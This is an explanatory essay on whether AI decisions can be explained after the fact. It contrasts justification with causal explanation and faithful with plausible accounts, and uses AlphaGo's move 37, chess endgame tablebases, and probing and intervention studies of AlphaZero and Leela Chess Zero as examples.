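# Can the reasoning of large language models be understood after the fact, as a game-playing system's move can?

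## What does it mean to explain a decision after it has been made?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision given after the decision has been made. It may come from a researcher studying the system that made the decision, or from the system itself when a user asks for its reasons. Such explanations are particularly necessary in artificial intelligence because its most capable systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions with billions of settings determined by automatic training. Engineers design the training process but don't choose what the network learns from it, so finding out what it learned takes research.

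Programs that play Go and chess give some ground for optimism. They have made moves that strong players took for mistakes, and the players could usually work out later why the moves were good. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer medical questions, write software and act on computers for their users. Can anyone explain one of their answers afterwards, as a commentator explains a move? This could mean explaining why the answer is good or what made the model produce it, and people often confuse the two. A commentator who shows why a surprising move was good may still know nothing about what made the program play it.

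### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of one. Take the unfinished sentence "The bank refused the". The program cuts it into tokens, looks up a list of numbers for each, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list that the network computes at one layer for one position in the text is an activation. In Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, each layer of the standard design adds to a running total:

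activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention mostly carries information between positions, so the activation at the final "the" comes to reflect the earlier words "bank" and "refused". The feed-forward block transforms the activation at each position separately and often adds facts learned in training.

After the last layer, the model converts its numbers back into words. For every token y in its vocabulary, it stores a list of numbers W_y. It multiplies this list entry by entry with the final activation h and adds up the results to get the token's score, written h · W_y in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. "Loan" might get 60 per cent and "request" 10. The program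 picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next. Training adjusts the network's settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a huge body of text. Later rounds reward useful answers.

Anyone who has the model's files can print every number the model computes in reaching a decision, but a printout of billions of multiplications is no use to someone who wants a reason.

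Many current models write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this text as one of several forms of explanation. Its tokens are produced like any others, and each goes back in as input, so the model can use the text as scratch paper. Researchers have had to test separately, by experiment, whether the text also shows how the model reached its answer.

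### What a game-playing system consists of

A Go or chess program like DeepMind's AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a board position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which indicates how promising the move looks. The value is a single number that estimates who is likely to win.

In tree search, the program tries out sequences of moves and replies before it chooses a move. Starting from the current position, it follows promising moves, gets the network's value for each position it reaches, and uses those values to update its estimates of the moves that led there. Suppose the policy gives one move a probability of 40 per cent and another 2 per cent. After thousands of trials, the search may find a strong reply to the first move, which lowers that move's estimated chance of winning, but no good reply to the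 second. The program then plays the second move. The search also leaves a record of positions, replies and estimates that any player can work through on a board. A language model leaves its text and its activations, but nobody can read activations just by looking at them.

### Three things an explanation can be for

Suppose a bank uses an automated system to sort loan applications, and the system rejects one from a woman who already has a lot of debt and missed two repayments last year. She asks why.

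The bank's officer might answer that people with her debts and her record often fail to repay, so refusing her was prudent. This is a justification, which gives reasons why an output is correct or good. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification need not describe the actual decision-making process. The officer could write this letter without having looked at the system, and it would justify the refusal just as well if the bank had decided by tossing a coin. People are still entitled to a justification. In an example from *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a work of philosophy, a system rates Lucie as high risk, and she is therefore owed a justification of that claim.

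Now suppose the bank's engineers rerun the application, changing one field at a time, and find that her debts and missed repayments barely move the score but her postcode moves it a lot. They now have the beginnings of a causal explanation, an account of what in the system and its input produced the output. This doesn't make the officer's letter false, since it may still be prudent to refuse her, but the letter answered a different question. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a definition that separates the two: an explanation answers "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" and a justification answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" It also warns that a rational-seeming basis for an otherwise unjustifiable decision can nudge people into not contesting it. From the letter alone, our applicant would never learn that she has a decent complaint about the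 use of her postcode.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between three kinds of reasons for action. Normative reasons count in favour of an act, motivating reasons are those for which the agent acted, and explanatory reasons explain why the act happened. *Making AI Intelligible* distinguishes the fact that Peter has betrayed John from the fact that John knows it. The betrayal may be an excellent reason for John to drop Peter as a friend, but it cannot be what moved John to do so if he has never heard of it. Justification concerns normative reasons, and causal explanation concerns explanatory ones. It is unclear what motivating reasons would be in a system that presumably has no mental states.

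The applicant may instead want to know whether she would get the loan if she changed something, which requires predicting what the system would do in a changed case. Banks could answer with a counterfactual such as "with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified", an example Rudin (2018) discusses in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If the system refused her because of her postcode, it would refuse her again after she paid off the $1,000. Even a true counterfactual may be the wrong one to give her. She might qualify either by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Rudin points out that the bank does not know which of these is easier for her.

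Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that methods that explain single decisions do not let anyone foresee how a system will behave in novel contexts. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this, and highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture would not have explained why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers then found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and after that the mistake was easy to predict. An officer who has watched a system make ten thousand loan decisions might predict its next one well without such knowledge, but those predictions become less reliable the less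 a new case resembles the earlier ones.

### Faithful and plausible

The officer's letter is convincing but gets the cause wrong. The standard terms come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's decision. The letter may be fine as a justification, but once the bank presents it as the cause of the refusal, it is plausible and unfaithful.

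An accurate explanation can also be hard to believe. The engineers could send the applicant a table of 4,000 weights, with a note that the second half of her postcode, combined with the hour she applied, pushed her score below the threshold. Even if every number were right, she would find the explanation absurd and quite possibly not believe it.

Plausible but unfaithful explanations are easy to produce in words. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, supplies a reason for each of the model's decisions. The generator learns what human explanations sound like, but nothing in its training ties it to the model's computation. They think the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

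People cannot reliably judge whether an explanation is faithful, since they would not need it if they already understood the model. Showing that people work better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, although none of the highlights would show what influenced the model's answer. Sun treats this kind of usefulness as a separate quality, utility, alongside plausibility and faithfulness.

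Accurate prediction doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. American courts use a commercial risk score, COMPAS, in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can match the scores of a system that doesn't. Whether COMPAS uses race is hard for outsiders to check because the system is a trade secret.

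An explanation probably can't be strictly faithful. It is shorter than the process it describes, so it leaves things out, and for some inputs the omissions will matter. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, and to stop looking for a single counter-example that disproves it. That seems right, but it leaves open how much faithfulness is enough, and a bank customer and a safety inspector could reasonably disagree about that.

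### Models built to be readable

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should build systems that need no explaining rather than explain opaque ones after the fact. In Rudin's view, a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the original model perfectly would be a readable replacement for it. An explanation that agrees with the model nine times in ten misleads its user the other time, and the user cannot tell when. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, similarly criticizes post-hoc methods for relying on approximations of the model's computation.

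A readable loan model could be a short list of rules. It might refuse an applicant who has both a bad past debt and too short a credit history, or at least four bad past debts, or both a recent missed payment and a high share of missed payments overall. Whichever rule applies is the reason for the refusal, and the bank can print it in the letter. This explanation is faithful because it is the computation itself.

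For data that come in meaningful columns, such as age, income or number of arrests, Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule model based on age, sex and past offences has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered a readable model instead and won a prize, and the opaque models did no better on that data. Rudin also argues more generally that limited data usually allow a great many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a set that large is likely to contain a readable one.

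The argument lacks examples for language. Text does not come in meaningful columns, and nobody has found a readable model that matches the large language models people use. One line of work trains language models with nearly all their internal connections set to zero, which leaves much smaller mechanisms to study. These models trade ability for readability, though the trade-off is less severe in larger models. Barez and colleagues report that keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of active connections remains difficult, and that training them takes far more computation than usual.

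The best evidence against giving up on inherently interpretable language models comes from the company Guide Labs. Its model Steerling-8B passes its computation through a layer of human-readable concepts, so that the score of each output token splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and a remainder. It scores within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which had 2 to 16 times as much training computation. This suggests that making a model readable reduces its performance less than most people assumed. But models of this size are a long way behind the strongest systems, and Madsen and colleagues promise an account only of the contributions that the design exposes, not of every part of the network. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs testing too. Researchers once made this claim about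 attention, but later work cast doubt on whether attention shows what a model relies on. The language models in wide use therefore have to be explained after the fact.

### Probes and interventions

Suppose the bank's system is a language model that reads whole application letters, and an auditor wants to know whether its activations contain the applicant's age. The auditor records the model's activations on a few thousand letters from people of known age, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations alone who is over sixty. If the probe succeeds on new letters, the activations contain that information.

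The probe's success does not show that the model uses the information. The auditor trains the probe separately, after the model is finished, and it plays no part in the loan decision. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers gave every training example the same value of some linguistic property, so that the property could not help a model with its task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the trained model's activations. The bank's system might likewise encode age as a by-product of reading the letter, with no effect on who gets a loan.

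To find out whether a piece of information affects the output, the auditor has to intervene by changing something and observing the result. The change can be to the input, as when the engineers swapped postcodes, or to an activation. If the probe has found a direction w in the activations that tracks age, the auditor can subtract the part of each activation h that lies along w, replacing h with h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w, and let the model finish its computation. If the decisions change, that is evidence that the model was using what the auditor removed, though the subtraction may also have damaged other information. If the decisions stay the same, that proves little, because the model may also represent the applicant's age elsewhere.

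## How is a game-playing system's move reconstructed?

The best-known case comes from March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge.

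Players often make shoulder hits, usually on the fourth line from the edge against a stone on the third. The defender gets a strip of territory along the edge, and the attacker gets stones that face the centre. AlphaGo played on the fifth line, which offered Lee a wider strip than usual. Go players traditionally considered that too much to give away so early in a game, and according to Envisioning's *Move 37*, the professional commentators first assumed the move was a mistake. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the English broadcast, placed the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it, because he thought someone had relayed the move wrongly.

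Lee took about 15 minutes to reply to the move. He had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." According to *Neuron Makers*, Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then helped DeepMind test it, said the move was not human and was beautiful.

AlphaGo reportedly estimated the chance that a human professional would play the move at about 1 in 10,000. This number measures only how unusual the move was, though people often quote it as a measure of the move's brilliance. AlphaGo had learned to predict what people play from records of human games, and it could easily have given a terrible move the same estimate.

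AlphaGo won the game, and commentators who had suspected that the stone was placed by mistake later called the move masterful. The usual explanation is that Lee got solid territory along the side, while AlphaGo got a stone whose influence on the centre was worth more on that board than the traditional rule allowed. This explanation justifies the move, but to find out why AlphaGo played it, we have to look at how it searched.

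### How the search settles on a move

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, introduced AlphaGo's policy and value networks. The search uses them in a loop:

1. Starting from the position on the board, the program picks a move by a fixed rule, then picks a reply for the opponent by the same rule, and carries on until it reaches a position it has not examined before.
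2. It runs the networks on the new position. Programmers call the policy's probability for a move its prior. AlphaGo also played the game out to the end with a smaller, faster policy, and combined the result with the value.
3. It goes back along the path it took. For each move on that path, it adds one to the move's count of visits and includes the new estimate in the move's average value.
4. It returns to the start and repeats this until its time runs out, then plays the move with the most visits.

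The rule in the first step gives every available move a score and picks the highest:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, on a scale from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). P is the move's prior, n is its number of visits, N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant that the programmers choose. The second part of the formula is a bonus for exploring, which is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move collects visits. It also grows slowly with N, so a move's bonus rises the longer the search goes without visiting it.

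Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 100 visits, 99 to move A and one to move B. The policy gives A a high probability and B a low one, but the visit to B returned a fairly good value.

| Move | Prior P | Value Q | Visits n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 99 | 2 × 0.60 × 10 / 100 = 0.12 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.56 | 1 | 2 × 0.02 × 10 / 2 = 0.20 | 0.76 |

The search therefore tries B next. If that trial and the next revealed a strong reply that lowered B's average to 0.45, B's score would fall to about 0.55 and the search would return to A. The search abandons most unlikely-looking moves this way after a few trials, so trying them takes little computation.

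Now suppose the search finds no strong reply and both values stay the same. B gets five visits in a row before A gets another. The two moves have equal visit counts after about 1,500 visits in total, and after 10,000, B has had about 8,000. The program plays B, although the policy rated it thirty times less likely than A. It chooses the move with the most visits because a high average over three visits may be luck, whereas a move with 8,000 visits has kept its value through 8,000 checks of what could follow.

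The search is much less likely to try a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000. An untried move has no average, so the program has to assume a starting value. If we add a move C to the example, with a prior of 0.0001 and a starting value of 0.50, its score before any visit is 0.50 + 0.0002 × √N. The search will not try C until it has made about 90,000 visits. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, checked the AlphaGo paper with this problem in mind and found nothing to suggest that the search evaluates every legal move at least once.

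The same mechanism may explain AlphaGo's one defeat in the match. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game reportedly also had a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo answered it badly, probably because its search had hardly explored the move beforehand.

Bailey concludes that move 37 must have had a very high value to overcome such a low prior. Bailey credits this value to the value network, which had learned from AlphaGo's games against itself, because the fast policy had learned from human positions. That inference is reasonable, but "very high" is probably too strong. A low prior mainly makes the search explore a move later. If the search then keeps finding the move good, a lead in value of a few hundredths is enough for it to be chosen, as it was for B.

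Move 37 was not inevitable, so a complete causal explanation of it would have to include chance. Chance affected training at several points, including which human positions the network was trained on and which earlier versions of itself it played against, so a second AlphaGo with the same design might never have learned to value such a move. Bailey thinks that even the AlphaGo that played in Seoul might have chosen a different move on another run, because its search also included random steps.

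### What the analyst has afterwards

Suppose an analyst has the program and a saved copy of the search that chose B. The visit counts alone give a shallow causal explanation: the program plays the most-visited move, and B had 8,000 visits to A's 2,000. The analyst can also explain the counts, since they came from the priors, the values and the rule, all of which the program can store. But the search record doesn't show why the networks produced those priors and values. To explain why the value network rates the positions that follow B highly, for example, the analyst would have to know what the network has learned.

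The record also contains an expected line of play. The analyst starts with B, takes the opponent's most-visited reply, then the most-visited answer to that, and so on for perhaps ten or twenty moves. Any good player can put the line on a board and see what B is supposed to achieve. The line is mainly a justification for B and only partly a causal explanation of the choice, because B's value is an average over thousands of positions and the line passes through very few of them. An analyst who reads the line as the program's plan will sometimes be wrong, since the average may depend more on what happens when the opponent replies differently.

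The program also values the alternatives at 0.50 for A and 0.56 for B, so by its estimate B wins about six more games in a hundred. These values helped cause the choice because the rule used them. They justify the choice only as far as the network that produced them is reliable, and a network can make the same error every time it evaluates a position.

The analyst can check whether move B was better than move A by having the program play both sides to the end of the game after each move. With a hundred games from each, 56 wins against 50 could easily be chance, so the analyst would need about a thousand from each, but these are easy to run and harm no one. If B still comes out ahead, the justification no longer rests only on the value network's estimate of the position, although it still depends on how well the program plays the rest of the game.

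Forcing A tests whether B was the better move. To learn what made the program choose B, the analyst has to change the program instead and search again from the same position. They could raise A's prior, lower c, or remove the value network's estimates so that only the fast playouts count. If B loses its lead only when the value network's estimates are removed, the choice depended on those estimates. If the program has random steps, the analyst would have to repeat each test several times.

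Nobody outside DeepMind could reconstruct AlphaGo's moves this way, because the company never released the program. Public discussion of move 37 therefore relies on the game record, the reported 1-in-10,000 estimate, and analysis by human players and other programs. A commentator with a strong modern Go program can justify the move very well and still know as little about its cause as the bank officer knew about the rejected loan.

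### When a line of play gives no reason

Some lines of play end in a result anyone can see. For example, Black plays a move, White has to answer it, and four moves later White's group is dead. A player who goes through such a line understands why the move works, and may well recognise the same trick in another game.

Move 37 is different because there was no sharp fight around it for a search to resolve. The likely replies are few, and they lead to shapes that strong players know. The move's value depends on whether those shapes will be good to have over the next 50 or 100 moves, which no line of play can settle. The line stops in a quiet position with a numerical evaluation that the player has to take on trust.

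One could argue that the justification is incomplete only because the program's lines are too short. If it could follow every line to the end of the game, it would not need estimates, and the justification would be complete. Chess endgame tablebases provide a real test of this idea. A tablebase is a database of every possible position with a few given pieces, along with the result of perfect play from each position. It contains no estimates, and every move it recommends comes with a proof.

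*How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) describes how Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built one of the first endgame tables, for a king and queen against a king and rook. The computer generated all 1.9 million legal positions and marked each checkmate with a zero. It took back one move from each checkmate and marked with a one the positions where a player could give mate at once. It then marked with a two the positions where every move by the defender led to a position it had already marked. It continued in this way, one step further from mate each time, until it had no more positions to mark. This took half a day, and no forced win in the finished table needed more than 31 moves.

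Textbooks treated this ending as a routine win for the queen. In Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world champion at correspondence chess, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, repeatedly tried to win it against Thompson's table and failed. The American grandmaster Walter Browne also failed, and later so did Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, though their attempt was a hurried one in a press room.

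Berliner and Day wanted to know the key ideas behind the table's defence, but they could not get an answer from the program or from Thompson. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote about their difficulty in a report that van Emden and Vellino quote at length in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. In Michie's words, "The program has no conceptual interface." A human teacher might have told Berliner and Day to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board, but the table contained only positions and moves, with no goals or themes.

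By the standards used so far, little is missing here. A proof justifies each move, and the causal explanation is complete: the program looked up the position and played the move it found there. Yet two strong players with access to both could not have used them to play the ending any better. They lacked an account short and general enough to apply to the next position. A person needs the same kind of account to predict a system's behaviour in a new case.

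Michie asked whether a person can understand how a program works and whether a person could carry it out. A program that searches from the bare rules of chess to the end of the game is easy to understand, but nobody can hold that many moves and replies in memory. Anyone can look up a position in a printed tablebase and play the move it lists, but without any idea what the move is for. Between these extremes, a programmer can divide the ending into stages, each with a goal a player would recognise, and have the program search only as far as the next goal. Michie called the region where a program passes both tests the "human window". He wanted researchers to find out whether such a window exists for each task and, if it does, to build the program inside it.

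A person cannot fully follow either AlphaGo's search or its value network. Any single step of the search can be followed, but not all of them together. The value network evaluates a position without showing intermediate steps, as a tablebase does, but its evaluation, unlike a tablebase's, is not proven correct.

Michie was also concerned with computers outside chess. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its operators on as supervisors. They could not understand what the computer was doing, so at first they intervened when it was running well. Later they learned to leave it alone, and then failed to intervene when they should have.

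The longer tablebase wins seem to suggest that some good play is beyond human understanding. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) presents a six-piece ending in which White needs 262 accurate moves to win, and in most cases the slightest inaccuracy gives an immediate draw. With seven pieces, there is a forced mate in 549. For eight, ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports a win in which the stronger side needs 584 moves just to reach a position that is effectively decided. Human players rely on rules of thumb in complex endings, but nobody has found any for these. Friedel calls the play of the larger tablebases completely incomprehensible. Michie (1989) similarly argued in a lecture that machine strategies are not necessarily explainable and that there are limits to the solutions people can grasp.

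But one of Friedel's stories should make us careful about declaring anything ungraspable. Peter Leko, a chess prodigy, was staying at Friedel's house at the age of 14 and said that of course he could win with the queen against the rook. He failed against the computer like everyone else. At breakfast the next day he said he had found the method, and then he played the ending flawlessly. He had worked it out in his head while lying in bed. Queen against rook had a human window all along, and the masters who failed had not found it yet.

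It is hard to say how far this carries over to a 262-move win. Leko's ending never takes more than 31 moves, and its positions have a lot in common. Nobody has proved that the long wins lack a short explanation, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The long wins may consist partly of exceptions that happen to work, in which case the table is already close to the shortest possible explanation.

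### Does anyone understand move 37?

AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) summarises a talk by Been Kim, who studies how to make AI systems interpretable. Kim divided ideas into those that humans can represent, those that machines can represent, and those that both can. Kim placed move 37 among the ideas that only machines can represent, and hoped for a language in which people could one day ask a system why it made such a move. Kim also thought that the move had expanded what Go players know, which suggests that people can come to represent ideas that only machines could represent before.

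Some players are more cynical about the explanations. Within minutes, commentators went from thinking the stone was misplaced, to not understanding the move, to remembering that such moves were bad, to conceding that it might be rather good. They had learned nothing new about the position except that a very strong program had chosen the move and its position had not collapsed. These players think experts devised the later explanations to fit the result, and that a stronger program could overturn them as AlphaGo overturned the old ones.

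Part of this criticism is fair. Google DeepMind (2017) attributed AlphaGo's strength to flexibility and "a lack of preconceptions", which would explain any surprising move equally well and so doesn't explain this one. But the prediction that stronger programs would overturn the verdict has failed on the main point. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) shows that KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same move 37.

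Move 37 was a good and shocking move, but analysis with modern Go programs shows that the balance of the game hardly changed then or over the next few moves. It also shows that Lee's reply was fine and that both players had other options about as good. According to AIhub's summary and many retellings, move 37 turned the course of the game. That explanation is plausible but wrong, as anyone can now check with a home computer.

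This still leaves open whether people understand the move or have only had it confirmed. A player who understands it should be able to judge whether a fifth-line shoulder hit would work on a new board. Professionals now play moves they would once have dismissed. Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion, told DeepMind that after AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore". Many weaker players have also replaced old opening patterns with new ones, but often only because a program rates the new ones higher, and they could not say what is wrong with the old ones.

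Even professionals seem to acquire the new judgement mostly through practice. They play, check their moves against a program, and gradually come to feel differently about certain shapes. One leading developer of Go programs doubts that anyone could give a practical explanation of move 37 in words that wasn't just a way of ending the conversation. That may be too pessimistic, since "the centre was worth more than the side here" is true and helps a player see where to look. But the player still wouldn't know how much more it was worth, or how to recognise the next such position, which takes a professional years to learn. Van Emden and Vellino argue that a chess grandmaster who already has a reasonable move in mind will probably not give it up for a better one displayed by a computer unless given reasons.

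KataGo agrees with AlphaGo on move 37, but the two programs seem to arrive at it differently. If the reported estimate is right, AlphaGo's policy gave the move almost no chance, and AlphaGo played it only because of its search. A recent KataGo network gives the move a prior of about 25 per cent before any search, so KataGo would consider it at once. The justification for the move is the same for both programs, since it concerns only the stones on the board. But an analyst who used KataGo's search to explain how AlphaGo came to play the move would wrongly conclude that AlphaGo's policy had favoured it from the start.

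## What has been found inside the networks that play games?

The network that supplies a search with its priors and values leaves no readable record of how it arrived at them.

Some networks now play well without any search. One is the policy network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a free chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, put the network's rating when playing alone at over 2600 on the website Lichess. Without search, Leela produces no line of moves to replay on a board, so anyone who wants the cause of a move has to look for it in the activations, as with a language model.

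### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether its activations contain human chess concepts anyway. They treated a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. For example, one rule gives 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 otherwise, while a mobility score measures how freely the pieces can move. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose programmers had encoded human knowledge as separate scores for things like king safety and threats. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own.

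AlphaZero's chess network has 20 main layers, each ending in 16,384 numbers. For every concept and layer, and at many stages of training, McGrath and colleagues trained a probe that gives each number a weight and adds up the results. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, so that the probe had to rely on a small part of the layer. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, tested them on other positions, and scored most of them with

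r² = 1 − (squared errors of the probe) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

Early in training, the probes could recover very little of Stockfish's overall evaluation. After 64,000 training steps, they recovered it from the tenth layer with an r² above 0.75. Many other concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. The probes could detect the opponent's checkmate threats more easily in later layers, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's possible moves without search.

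Some of the probes' failures are also informative. In 12 positions, a probe rated White's chances far higher than Stockfish's evaluation did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search will find them. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange of queens, so its network has to account for the capture.

McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. A probe for king safety may be detecting something else that usually accompanies a safe king. Changing one concept to test its effect is also difficult, because chess concepts are entangled. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. The study shows that AlphaZero's network encodes many of the concepts chess commentators use, but an explanation based on those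 concepts could still give the wrong reason for a move.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes like these can find only concepts that somebody has thought to look for. Been Kim, who placed move 37 among the ideas that only machines can represent, was also one of the researchers who tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. They ran a search on each position and compared the line AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected. Then they looked for a direction v in the network's activations such that

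v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at every step, where z stands for the activations at that point in the line. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality. They also kept v as simple as possible, with most of its entries at or near zero. Such a direction may stand for something that AlphaZero's preferred lines have more of, such as space or active pieces.

The researchers tried to teach each direction to an earlier version of AlphaZero by training that version on example positions, and this test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the directions. They dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

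Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted a set of puzzles built around three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results are anonymous.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
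|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are based on very few puzzles. Each test seems to have had 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the other, which would make the total 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth player improved by a single puzzle. Nobody took both tests without the lesson in between, so easier puzzles in the second test could explain part of the improvement. But the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which suggests that the scores understate what they learned.

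The players' comments are better evidence that they learned something. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, and in one line this lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained what was wrong with the pawn on h6. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

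So at least some of AlphaZero's ideas seem to lie within Michie's human window, even though nobody had a name for them and the grandmasters were taught only with examples. It is less clear that these ideas caused AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues showed that strengthening the direction for a known strategic theme made the policy better at puzzles on that theme. But the grandmasters' scores measure whether people can predict AlphaZero's moves, and people could learn to do that from an idea that merely tends to accompany the real cause.

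### Looking ahead without a search

Leela's network is better suited to causal tests than AlphaZero's. It is a transformer, the design used for language models, and it processes the board's 64 squares as a language model processes tokens. Each square has its own activation at each layer, so researchers can change what the network has stored about one square while leaving the others unchanged.

Jenner and colleagues used this to test whether the network represents its own later moves. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. If Leela's network chooses the knight move because of the rook move that follows, its activation for h4 should affect that choice before any rook has gone there.

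To test this, the researchers altered the position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, so that the knight move was no longer best. They ran the network on both versions, then ran it on the original again, but replaced the activation for one square at one layer with the one from the altered version. If the knight move's probability fell, the original activation had held information the choice depended on.

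Across all the puzzles, the square of the player's follow-up move mattered far more than most others. Replacing its activation at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, replacing the activation of the most important of the remaining 61 squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

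The researchers also found a route by which this information travels. Attention consists of many units called heads, each with its own table of how strongly every square draws on every other. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the first move. Setting that single entry in its table to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a bigger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together. A probe could also predict the follow-up move with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random settings, so its accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned.

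This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone could provide. But it covers only one line of play in each puzzle, and the researchers used only puzzles that Leela solves and that seemed to require looking ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines and found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, though the fourth was hard to read. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela's policy was split about evenly between two good moves. Disrupting the follow-up to one of these moves often made the other more likely, so the network seems to represent more than one line at a time.

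Cruz concedes that we cannot tell from this evidence whether Leela is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. A general method for looking ahead should not depend on where the opponent captures, but the head in layer 12 responds strongly when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and hardly at all in some other kinds of puzzle.

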